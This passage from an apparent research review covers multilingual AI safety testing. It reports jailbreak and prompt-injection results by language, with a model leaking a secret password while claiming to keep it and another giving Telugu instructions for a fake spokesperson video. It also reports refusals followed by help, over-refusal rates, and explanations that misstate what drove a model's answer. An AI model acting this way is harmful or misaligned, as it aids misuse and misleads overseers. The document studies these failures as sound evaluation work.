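Prompts can also favour English when they are refined in that language. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with 1,235 harmful requests in English and Korean, covering subjects such as terrorism and weapons. Red-teamers had refined the prompts in English, using jailbreak tactics that worked on American models. The responses scored about 10 points lower in Korean on a scale from 0 to 100 that weights harmful content by severity.

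The researchers then removed the jailbreak tactics and asked for the same things directly. The average difference between the languages fell to about 1 percentage point, but its direction depended on the type of model. Five closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, whereas five open ones complied 6 points more often. The tactics had evidently become less effective in translation, which had hidden the open models' weakness in Korean. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) likewise found that text-based attacks worked less well in Mexican Spanish than in American English. Weakened tactics can't explain the Grok result, because MultiJail's prompts are plain requests.

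Some models refused harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean, so part of the difference in scores came from general caution, and a lower score in Korean was not always an improvement.

Lee and colleagues also repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. The average unsafe-response rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were all safer in the low-resource languages, by less than half a percentage point. Mistral Large 3 still gave more unsafe responses in low-resource languages, by 8.8 points, as did Llama 3.1-8B, by 17.4. The earlier view thus still describes some models, but the Stanford study was unlikely to find them because it covered only models sold as commercial services.

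An open model can, however, give fewer unsafe answers in a language with less available text. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that Olmo-32B gave unsafe answers to 25.1% of translated prompts in Bengali but only 7.8% in Amharic, which has less text. OpenAI's gpt-oss stayed below 3% in both languages. Olmo's lower rate in Amharic may mean that it is safer in that language, or that it understands the language too poorly to give harmful answers.

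### Models that do not understand the prompt

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had looked safer in low-resource languages because it failed to understand them. They had GPT-4.1 mini flag responses in which Grok had not understood the prompt's language. It flagged 4.0% of the responses in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and under 1% in Bengali and English. Excluding these responses and those the service had blocked raised Grok's unsafe-response rate from 15.4% to 16.1% in Javanese and from 22.0% to 22.3% in English, so the reversal remained. The check would miss a fluent answer to a misunderstood question, because they told GPT-4.1 mini to count any engagement with the content as understanding.

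Failure to understand the prompt matters much more for older and smaller models. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, gave six models 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language graded a sample of about 120 responses per model in each language, recording separately whether the response was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt.

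| Model | Harmful in English (%) | Harmful in Yoruba (%) | Understood in English (%) | Understood in Yoruba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 6 | 98 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 41 | 50 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 31 | 74 | 31 |
| Aya 101 | 60 | 25 | 68 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 11 | 82 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13 | 1 | 99 | 8 |

Four of the six models gave harmful responses less often in Yoruba than in English, but three of those four understood fewer than a third of the Yoruba prompts. Only Gemini seems to have been safer in a meaningful sense, since it understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts and refused 55%. Even so, its harmful-response rates of 13% in English and 6% in Yoruba differ by only about eight responses. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) also attributes low unsafe-response rates in Swahili to models' inability to write the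 language.

The comprehension figures also have problems. They show GPT-4o mini understanding Yoruba better than English, which is hard to believe. The model refused 47% of the English prompts, and the annotators may have counted many of those refusals as failures to understand. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to more prompts than it understood, perhaps because it sometimes repeated an abusive prompt word for word.

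### Mistranslated prompts

Native speakers rated MultiJail's 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations for the Stanford study. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, which is surprising because native speakers had also translated the benchmark.

Poor translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones, but they were so rare that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. They had more effect on the extremes. Zhang and colleagues traced six of the 50 most extreme values to severe mistranslations, when about two would be expected by chance. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about heating it, and a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling them medicine. Translation errors can also make a model look safer. Marx and Dunaiski suspected this had happened with their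 machine-translated prompts in Xhosa and Zulu.

The car prompt also affects the study's conclusions about types of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons, with smaller gaps for more abstract harms such as discrimination. Among the 100 highest values of τ, theft had the highest average, at 4.0. But at least seven of the 18 theft entries are the car prompt in different languages, with values from 5.0 to 8.6. Without those seven, the average for theft would fall to about 2.1, slightly below the 2.2 for discrimination. Weapons, at 2.7, still fit the pattern. Language and type of harm together explain only 8% of the variation in τ, so most gaps are specific to a single prompt.

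After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, low-resource languages had more prompts that were harder than in English. The share was 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. A model can therefore be safer in Javanese than in English overall and still fail in Javanese on some prompts it handles well in English.

Translation errors don't explain all the gaps between languages. Native speakers examined 30 prompts that had extreme gaps despite perfect translations, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these prompts mentioned things specific to the United States, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers, and others sounded less threatening in translation. Because the sample was so small, these mismatches are only a plausible explanation for some gaps.

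### Errors by the judge

A judge distorts the comparison if it makes more mistakes in one language than in another. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Yoruba, and the judge catches 95% of the unsafe answers in English but only 60% in Yoruba. The measured rates will be 9.5% and 6%, so the model will look safer in Yoruba.

LLM judges tend to be less reliable outside English. Lee and colleagues compared 14 judges with human graders, and 13 agreed less with the humans on Korean translations than on the English originals. For Claude Opus 4.5, kappa fell from 0.80 to 0.65. In *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, judges and humans agreed on about 80% of responses in Swahili but on fewer than 60% in Yoruba and Igbo.

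*IndicSafeEval* (2026) found a less serious problem in Indian languages, where the unsafe-response rates reported by human and LLM judges differed by only 5 to 9 points. But similar rates can hide disagreements about individual responses, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Attacks make grading harder in any language. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked LLM judges against 6,442 human-labelled responses and found them only slightly better than chance on average. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint test by government institutes, concluded that LLM judges still need human oversight.

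In the Stanford study, two people each graded 300 responses, only 30 per language, and agreed with GPT-5.2 about which were safe on 93% and 97% of them. Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro regrade 9,450 responses from three configurations. The unsafe-response rates changed by less than 4 percentage points, although GPT-4o mini's rose from 6.6% to 9.7%.

Errors of this size could change the ranking of languages with similar rates, but they are unlikely to explain the results for Grok. For Grok's true rate to be the same in Bengali as in English, GPT-5.2 would have to have missed about 44% of the unsafe responses in Bengali while catching nearly all of them in English. The human check is too small to rule this out, but it shows no sign of errors that large.

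The scoring rule can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) translated 50 harmful requests into four low-resource languages and tested three small open models. The success rate was 96.0% when every response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when an LLM judge looked for specific and convincing harmful content. In a sample of 50 responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Judges also disagree about what counts as a valid reply. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o marked 94 of Llama-3-8B's responses to the MultiJail prompts in Swahili as invalid, while Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 71.

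### Random variation between responses

A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful English prompts to four open models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). A judge labelled each response, and the label varied between runs for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. At a temperature of 1.0, changing only the seed changed the label on 13% to 24% of prompts. Some of these changes come from the judge, which doesn't always label the same response the same way.

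For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends ten responses per prompt when combining results from different temperatures. Zhang and colleagues collected ten per prompt at each setting, and when they split the responses in half and estimated τ from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90.

Zhang and colleagues also found that more prompts got a mixture of safe and unsafe responses in the low-resource languages Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, so a test with one response per prompt is least reliable in those languages. Mixed responses are also a safety problem because people can ask again. If each response to a prompt has a 5% chance of being unsafe and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe response in ten is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

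Unsafe-response rates are therefore comparable only if they allow the same number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing rates that allow different numbers of attempts to comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. Comparing GPT-4's 79% for four low-resource languages with its 1% for English would be the same mistake.

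## Tests by government institutes and AI developers

People checked only 30 responses per language in the Stanford study. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI, checked far more in a joint exercise completed by February 2025. Singapore's institute led the exercise, with other participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

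### How the joint exercise worked

The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), two models with downloadable weights, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Newer models have replaced both, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but few other studies have had native speakers review so many responses. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, anonymises the two models' results.

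The full set had 699 prompts from three benchmarks. Of these, 400 came from AILuminate and covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, and 48 came from the Japanese benchmark AnswerCarefully and covered private and sensitive information. The other 251 came from CyberSecEval and were prompt injections, which are designed to make a model break an earlier instruction, for example by revealing a password it was told to keep secret. The institutes produced over 6,000 new translations, partly by having native speakers correct machine translations. For Cantonese and Farsi, they used only some of the prompts and none of the prompt injections.

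A third model judged the responses. Human reviewers then recorded whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and their labels overrode the model's. An acceptable response had to be safe and relevant, so either a refusal or a harmless answer could qualify.

### Results by language

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The first model stayed above 80% in every language and the second above 60%, and both stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, even in high-resource languages such as Japanese and Mandarin. The choice of model sometimes mattered more than the language. In Swahili, the models' rates differed by up to 31 percentage points for a single type of harm.

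The models were weakest against prompt injections, especially outside English. Japan's institute found that these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. The first model's results on AnswerCarefully were similar in both languages, with 91.7% of its responses acceptable in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one prompt.

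France's institute found an average gap of only about 1 point between French and English, but there were larger gaps in both directions on specific topics. Both models did 8 to 10 points worse in French on prompt injections and 6 to 8 points better on questions about private information. Privacy scores in English were also unusually low in the exercise as a whole, about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

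The prompt injections mostly test which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, not whether it helps with a crime. The institutes also put both instructions in a single message, so it was less clear which one the model should follow. A model could pass by misunderstanding the prompt. One French prompt told the model to avoid discussing space travel and then asked it to decode a sentence about the Moon landing. The model wrongly decoded the sentence as a question about the world's largest country, and its response counted as acceptable. The results therefore show a weakness outside English but are a poor measure of how a model treats an ordinary harmful request.

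South Korea's institute also compared the Korean and English responses to each prompt. It tested 251 prompt injections on two models, which gave 502 pairs of responses. In 98 pairs the attack succeeded only in Korean because the content of the responses differed, and in 29 it succeeded only in English. The success rate was therefore about 14 percentage points higher in Korean, but the outcome differed in about 25% of the pairs. In the Cantonese tests, which included no prompt injections, a response was about as likely to be acceptable only in English as only in Cantonese.

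The institutes attribute over 80% of such mismatches to real differences between the responses, not to the reviewers' subjectivity. Random variation could still explain some of these differences, because the institutes analysed only one response per prompt. They repeated the tests in English and Japanese, but report only that the overall results were consistent.

### Where the judge and the reviewers disagreed

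*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a first account of the exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reported that the judge's results looked fairly similar across languages. Human reviewers then found errors in them, especially in Telugu and Farsi. In the full report, the judge and the reviewers disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9%), so judges can evidently have trouble in high-resource languages too. The rates for the other languages were 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean.

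These percentages may combine disagreements about safety with disagreements about what counts as a refusal. In French, the judge and the reviewers disagreed about acceptability 3% of the time, but about refusals in 8% of the AILuminate and AnswerCarefully responses.

Japan's institute published the counts for its 400 AILuminate prompts, which separate the two:

| | Unacceptable, human | Unacceptable, judge | Refusals, human | Refusals, judge |
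|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 152 | 67 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 224 | 150 |

The judge model flagged only 52 of the 111 responses that the Japanese reviewers found unacceptable, and it flagged none that they accepted. Using its judgments alone would have put the rate of unacceptable responses at 6.5% instead of 13.9%.

All these disagreements ran in the same direction, so the reviewers may simply have been stricter than the judge. In one debatable example, someone with a lock of a named person's hair asks whether it can be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needs and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this as factual with a warning, while the human reviewer thought that the detail and tone encouraged the test. The reviewers could also see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them agree with it more often.

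The judge's standard may have varied between languages. It accepted an English request for a ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who uses illegal ammunition, but objected to a Farsi version in which the hero had an Afghan name. Both the name and the language changed, so either could explain the difference.

### What refusals contain

France's institute found that both models refused about 60% of prompts on average. In Mandarin, the models refused 44% and 23% of the AILuminate prompts, and 73% and 58% of the AnswerCarefully prompts. In Japanese, they refused 38% and 56% of the AILuminate prompts.

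These rates are not comparable between languages, because the reviewers counted refusals differently. The French reviewers counted as refusals some responses that gave a warning followed by harmless general information. The Mandarin reviewers counted a response that called an activity illegal and suggested legal methods only if it also declined outright. A low refusal rate does not necessarily mean that a model's responses are unsafe. In Japanese, the first model did not refuse 62% of the AILuminate prompts, but only 20% of its responses were unacceptable. Some of the prompts were harmless, and a response can be safe without being a refusal.

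Most refusals came with a reason or a lawful alternative. When asked how to download pirated software undetected, one model declined and explained that piracy is illegal, unfair to developers and a common source of malware. It then suggested free software, trial versions and student discounts.

The French reviewers found a justification in every refusal. Reviewers for other languages described the refusals but did not count how many gave reasons. Most refusals in Malay and Telugu gave reasons or alternatives, while those in Swahili ranged from detailed legal explanations to a single short sentence. Farsi refusals also gave reasons, but the reviewer thought the supporting information was better in English.

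A refusal can give a good reason even when the model has misread the request, so a check of the reason alone would miss the mistake. One model, asked in Telugu about the ethnicity of a pupil at a Japanese school, garbled the names of the pupil and the school. It then declined to answer because, it said, it had no access to private information about individuals.

### Indirect refusals

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi as less direct than in English, and attributes this to politeness. The best evidence is from Farsi, in which models tended to explain first and decline later, or never declined explicitly, while many English refusals began with "I cannot". The judge often missed a Farsi refusal unless it came at the start of the response.

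The evidence for the other three languages is weaker. One of the example French refusals opens by directly saying that the model cannot give legal advice. In the main Korean example, the user asks whether trademark law is unfair to small creators. In English the model corrected the user's assumptions, and in Korean it called for more support for small creators, but it did not refuse in either language. For Japanese, the judge missed more than half of one model's refusals, which would fit indirect wording but could have other causes.

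Politeness also can't easily explain why models responded in the wrong language. On the AILuminate prompts in Japanese, at least one model gave 62% of its responses in English. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and one did so for 35% of the Farsi prompts. The indirect Farsi refusals may also have occurred because the models learned a standard way to refuse from English examples and did not fully carry it over to Farsi. Researchers could test this by comparing the models' refusals with ones written by Farsi speakers.

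A difference in politeness alone does not make a model's refusals inconsistent. If a model refuses the burglary question in English and then mentions the harm to the family, but in Farsi mentions the harm before refusing, the decision and the reason are the same in both languages.

When asked about creating malware, one model called it unethical in English and gave information about ethical software development. In Farsi, it gave only general information about software development and did not mention malware. Neither response helped the user create malware, but only the English one gave a reason for not helping. A Farsi speaker might recognise the change of subject as a polite refusal or might think the model had misunderstood. The institutes did not test how users interpret such responses.

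Some of the Farsi responses differed from the English ones in substance. When asked about denying girls an education, the model strongly condemned the idea in English, but in Farsi it said girls could benefit from education and disagreed only subtly. When asked what to do about a neighbour who makes unlicensed firearms, in English it advised avoiding the neighbour and telling the authorities, but in Farsi it recommended talking to the neighbour directly. When asked for secret defence information, it refused in both languages, but in Farsi it then recommended sharing such information through messaging apps. Politeness might explain the first difference, but not the other two.

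These failures were uncommon. Of 496 Farsi responses, 21 were unacceptable when the corresponding English response was acceptable. The judge accepted responses with unsafe details like these.

A model also should not always refuse the same requests in every language. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese responses under Canadian law because its reviewer had Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright in Canada, so a request to copy the poem, meant to test for copyright violations, was harmless.

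### Warnings followed by harmful content

The judge and the reviewers disagreed most often over responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. The reviewers noted this in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, but it also happened in French and English. In English, it was common in responses about privacy, such as one that called tracing someone's address a breach of privacy and then outlined how it might be done.

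In Malay, models sometimes said they could not help and then immediately helped, often describing the request in milder words. A model answering in French said it could not reveal a password, but added that the password was not "Delta012", which was the actual password. The judge counted this as keeping the secret.

The clearest difference between languages came from a request for help with an advertising campaign that would use a fake video of a brand's spokesperson without permission. Both models refused when prompted in English. When the prompt was in Telugu, both replied in English, and one gave step-by-step instructions followed by a short section on ethics. The judge accepted this response because it discussed ethics.

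A model can object to a request but still help with it, giving the same reasons it would give in a proper refusal. A study that compared only the stated reasons might find the model consistent across languages and miss that it had helped. Researchers therefore need to grade the whole response.

The human reviewers treated warnings differently. The Cantonese reviewer accepted a response that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because it carried a warning and the guidelines seemed to allow it, but questioned the rule. The Japanese reviewer had rejected the much milder response about the DNA test. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. Small differences between languages in the exercise may therefore reflect the reviewers' judgements as much as the models' behaviour.

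### What developers report

AI developers publish the results of their own safety tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) report tests that used harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The requests cover 16 areas of the company's usage policy. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in the same seven languages.

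All the cards give one combined figure for the seven languages. Anthropic tests each model through the API, the interface programmers use, and in its chat app, Claude.ai, which gives the model standing instructions that include safety rules. Neither test includes the additional safeguards in Anthropic's live products.

| | Unsafe responses, API (%) | Unsafe responses, Claude.ai (%) | Over-refusal, API (%) | Over-refusal, Claude.ai (%) |
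|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The combined figures still limit how badly a model could have done in any one language. If each of the seven languages had the same number of prompts, the failure rate in one language could be at most seven times the average, which would happen only if the other six had no failures. For Fable 5.1 on Claude.ai, that maximum is about 3.3% for unsafe responses and 2.4% for over-refusal. Through the API, its over-refusal rate was 0% overall and therefore 0% in every language.

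The limit is much less informative for unsafe responses through the API. Fable 5.1's average of 5.33% could mean a rate of about 37% in one language and zero in the other six or, less extremely, 4% in six languages and about 13% in the seventh. Readers can't tell from the card whether the model was equally safe in all seven languages, or whether the instructions on Claude.ai help equally in each.

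The tests also leave out most of the languages in which academic researchers found the largest gaps, such as Yoruba, Zulu, Swahili and Bengali. A low average over seven widely spoken languages is not evidence that a model is safe in the omitted languages.

The cards describe how the models refuse but don't break this down by language. Anthropic found that Opus 5 more often explained what was wrong with a request, while Opus 4.8 was more inclined to decline flatly. The longer explanations sometimes revealed too much. In one case, Opus 5 refused to help with coordinated fake social media posts but explained enough to help the user anticipate how platforms detect them.

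Fable 5.1 sometimes refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details. In Anthropic's example, a user asked for a drug dose to inject, and the model declined to name one but gave specific instructions for making an injection safer. Anthropic grades such responses strictly, and many of those it marked as unsafe discouraged drug use. These responses are less serious than the Telugu instructions for a fake video, but they show that recent models can still refuse a request and still give unwanted help.

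OpenAI tests its models on jailbreaks and on difficult conversations drawn from actual use. The sections on these tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give no results by language. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all its tests of safe responses, but the results don't show how much of any improvement applies to Hindi, for example.

### Industry guidance and the New Delhi commitments

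The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* in July 2026. The document recommends reporting results separately by language, type of harm and testing method, instead of combining them into a single score. It also recommends reporting how often human graders disagree, and checking an LLM judge in each language before relying on it. The joint exercise supports that last recommendation, since the judge performed so differently in Japanese and English.

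Anthropic's cards do not follow the advice on separate results in their general safety tests. However, the advice is not binding and concerns tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Developers also have reasons to keep parts of those tests secret. Prompts about weapons can contain dangerous information, and each additional translator or translation service could leak it. Publishing a failure rate for each language would reveal less than publishing the prompts, but it could show attackers in which language a model fails most often.

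The Frontier Model Forum also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product, so that the developer can tell whether a failure comes from the model or from a filter. For the most dangerous subjects, it wants developers to measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do, including what they could find by searching the web in their own language. An answer in Swahili adds little if it repeats easily available Swahili text, but could add a lot if the information were otherwise available only in English.

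Since no developer can test thousands of languages thoroughly, the Forum proposes full testing in a set of priority languages, basic testing in others and a minimum standard of safety for low-resource ones. It wants jailbreak tests to cover more languages, because an attacker can use a language that few customers speak. It also advises developers to have native speakers attempt the jailbreaks, and to write tests in the target language instead of only translating English ones. The Forum states that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and then only in a few high-resource ones. It gives no figures for this, but its member companies are well placed to know.

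Developers had already acknowledged the gap in testing in the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the signatories recognised the need to strengthen models' multilingual abilities and to develop tests for under-represented languages and cultures. A developer could meet that need with private tests, so recognising it is not a promise to publish results for each language.

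## Explanations written in a different language from the question

A bank in India may receive complaints in Hindi while the staff who check its chatbot's decisions read only English. The bank could have the model explain its decisions in English, but those explanations can misstate the complaint. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who writes in Hindi that a payment has left their account but the money has not arrived. The model sometimes reports this in English as a failed transaction, so staff would not know to look for the missing money.

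A bilingual colleague could spot that mistake by comparing the two texts. Most of the paper is about a less visible problem. When a model has to explain its decision in English, it may cite different evidence, and that evidence may have less to do with how it decided.

### The experiment and its three measures

Banerjee and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on three tasks. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the fact-checking task, it decides whether a passage supports a claim. In the third, it classifies posts as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The researchers machine-translated English test items into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali.

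For each item, the model gave a label, copied one to three phrases from the input as evidence, and wrote a short explanation. The prompt asked for the explanation either in the language of the input or in English. The input and the quoted phrases stayed in the original language in both cases, so the researchers could test both sets of quotes the same way. They also ran the tasks entirely in English for comparison.

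Suppose a model has to label the sentence "The food was cold and the waiter was rude" as praise or a complaint. It chooses "complaint" and quotes "cold" as its evidence. Comprehensiveness measures whether the label changes when the researchers hide the quoted words. Sufficiency measures whether the label stays the same when they hide everything else. The third measure, agreement with the evidence that people chose, is twice the number of words the two selections share, divided by the sum of their word counts. If people chose "cold" and "rude", the model's agreement is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67.

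| | Model quotes "cold" | Model quotes "cold" and "rude" |
|---|---|---|
| Does hiding the quoted words change the label? (comprehensiveness) | No: 0 | Yes: 1 |
| Do the quoted words alone give the same label? (sufficiency) | Yes: 1 | Yes: 1 |
| Agreement with people's choice | 0.67 | 1 |

"Cold" alone is enough to justify the label, but hiding it would not have changed the label, because "rude" would have led to the same answer. Scores for a whole task are averages, so a comprehensiveness of 0.7 means hiding the quoted words changed the label in 70% of the examples.

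### Results for inference and fact-checking

Switching the explanation to English lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. Each cell below shows the figure for an explanation in the language of the input, followed by the figure for one in English.

| Inference task | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
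| Qwen, Chinese | 0.577 → 0.507 | 0.341 → 0.409 | 0.597 → 0.516 |
| Qwen, Hindi | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.253 → 0.387 | 0.417 → 0.467 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.659 → 0.484 | 0.279 → 0.402 | 0.500 → 0.538 |
| Qwen, Bengali | 0.488 → 0.419 | 0.398 → 0.451 | 0.375 → 0.507 |
| Llama, Chinese | 0.635 → 0.573 | 0.298 → 0.362 | 0.129 → 0.379 |
| Llama, Hindi | 0.678 → 0.604 | 0.271 → 0.334 | 0.545 → 0.509 |
| Llama, Arabic | 0.781 → 0.662 | 0.194 → 0.289 | 0.391 → 0.512 |
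| Llama, Bengali | 0.445 → 0.401 | 0.412 → 0.468 | 0.267 → 0.472 |

The largest change in this task was for Qwen in Hindi. Hiding the words it quoted changed its label in 72% of examples when it explained itself in Hindi, but in only 46% when it explained itself in English. This measure, called comprehensiveness, fell less in Bengali, while Qwen's agreement with people rose from 0.375 to 0.507. Banerjee and colleagues call this a trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness, because the quoted evidence looks better to a person but affects the model's answer less. Bilingual annotators rated how convincing a sample of explanations was, and their ratings correlated with agreement at 0.67, so agreement is a reasonable but rough measure of plausibility.

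In one Hindi example, Qwen had to decide whether "She used an umbrella because of the rain" follows from "It was raining, so she took an umbrella and left the house." When explaining in Hindi, it quoted both "it was raining" and "took an umbrella", and hiding the two phrases changed its answer. When explaining in English, it quoted only "it was raining", and hiding that phrase did not change its answer. The English explanation, that the rain directly supported the claim about the umbrella, still read well.

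Qwen's comprehensiveness fell even further on fact-checking, from 0.579 to 0.101 in Hindi and from 0.931 to 0.500 in Chinese. Llama's fell by between 0.03 and 0.20. Across all three tasks, the fall was statistically significant in 19 of the 24 combinations, and most of the exceptions were in Bengali.

Agreement between the models' quotes and people's choices changed less predictably when the explanation was in English. It rose in 12 of the 16 combinations for inference and fact-checking, and three of the four exceptions were in Chinese. On fact-checking in Chinese, agreement fell for both models, so the English explanations were less faithful without being more plausible. On inference in Chinese, Llama's agreement rose, but from an unusually low 0.129.

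The models' accuracy changed by at most 0.01 when the language of the explanation changed, so they probably understood the input equally well in both cases. This matters because asking a model to explain itself can make it less accurate, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note. But a model can be equally accurate in both cases and still label some items differently, just as it can refuse equally often in two languages but refuse different requests.

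In 18 of the 24 combinations, comprehensiveness was higher when the input and explanation were both in the other language than when both were in English, so the results do not show that explanations are generally less faithful outside English. Higher comprehensiveness could also mean that a model is less sure of its answers in those languages, so that hiding almost any words would change them. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) also found, in most of its tests, that reasoning traces on knowledge tasks were more faithful in lower-resource languages. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), which used maths problems, the verdicts of Gemma and Qwen models matched their internal signals more often in underrepresented languages than in English, but the opposite was true for Llama 3.1-8B.

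### The different result for hate speech

On hate speech, English explanations again had lower comprehensiveness. The fall was about 0.2 for both models in Chinese. In the other three languages, it was between 0.05 and 0.11 for Qwen and almost nothing for Llama (at most 0.022). Agreement with people rose in four of the eight model-language combinations and fell in the other four, with the largest fall for Qwen in Bengali, from 0.359 to 0.280.

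Banerjee and colleagues suggest that slang and culturally specific expressions get lost when a model explains a post in English. In one of their examples, a Chinese post uses a slur for a group, calls its members trash and tells them to leave the city. Llama labelled the post hate speech. In its Chinese explanation, it quoted the slur and the word "trash", and hiding that phrase changed the label to offensive. In its English explanation, it left out the slur and quoted the rest of the insult, and hiding those words did not change the label. A moderator reading only the English explanation would not learn that the label depended on the slur.

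The example fits the explanation, but the dataset is a weak test of it. The researchers translated the posts from English, so the Chinese versions contain only slang that a translation system could produce. Posts written by Chinese speakers might show a larger effect.

The paper also estimates how common each pattern is, but these estimates are hard to reconcile with its averages. The estimates for Qwen on hate speech are that comprehensiveness fell in 69% of examples and rose in 13%. Since hiding the words either changes a label or does not, the average should have fallen by 56 percentage points, but it fell by 5 to 19, depending on the language. The estimates may describe a selected sample, so the averages are the better evidence.

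### Why the requested language can affect the quotes

The language of the explanation made a difference even though the models quoted their evidence before writing the explanation. A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and everything in the prompt can influence each word it produces. An instruction to explain the answer in English can therefore affect which Hindi phrases the model copies.

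The researchers also had the models write the explanation before quoting the evidence, to check whether the order mattered. With English explanations, Qwen's comprehensiveness and agreement changed by less than 0.01 in every task and language. Llama's results on the inference task were just as stable. The models quoted largely the same phrases in either order. On a scale where 1 means identical quotes, the average overlap was 0.78 according to the main text and 0.87 according to the appendix. The instruction in the prompt therefore seems to matter more than having already written an explanation in English.

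The researchers also reworded the prompt in five ways for the inference task. For Qwen in Hindi, comprehensiveness typically varied by about 0.03 between wordings, far less than the gap of 0.258 between Hindi and English explanations. The smaller gaps are less reliable. Llama's gap in Bengali, for example, was only 0.044, not much more than the variation from rewording.

All three measures apply only to the quoted phrases. The researchers did not test whether the explanations that followed were faithful. A model could quote the right words and misdescribe their role, or quote the wrong words and still give a faithful explanation. The study's main finding is therefore limited to how a request for English changes the evidence quoted with an explanation.

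### Limits of hiding words

Hiding words is an imperfect way to find out what caused an answer. In the restaurant example, "cold" may well have contributed to the label, but hiding it has no effect because "rude" is enough. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked Tulu-2 7B, an older open model, to name the most important word in short English posts. Hiding that word changed the model's label only 12% of the time. They then hid each word in turn to find the most influential one, and even hiding that word changed the label only 34% of the time. Most of the labels evidently did not depend on any single word, so a low score does not always mean that the model named the wrong one.

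Training can help, at least in English. When Doi and colleagues trained the model on the influential words they had found, its score on new posts rose from 12% to 30%.

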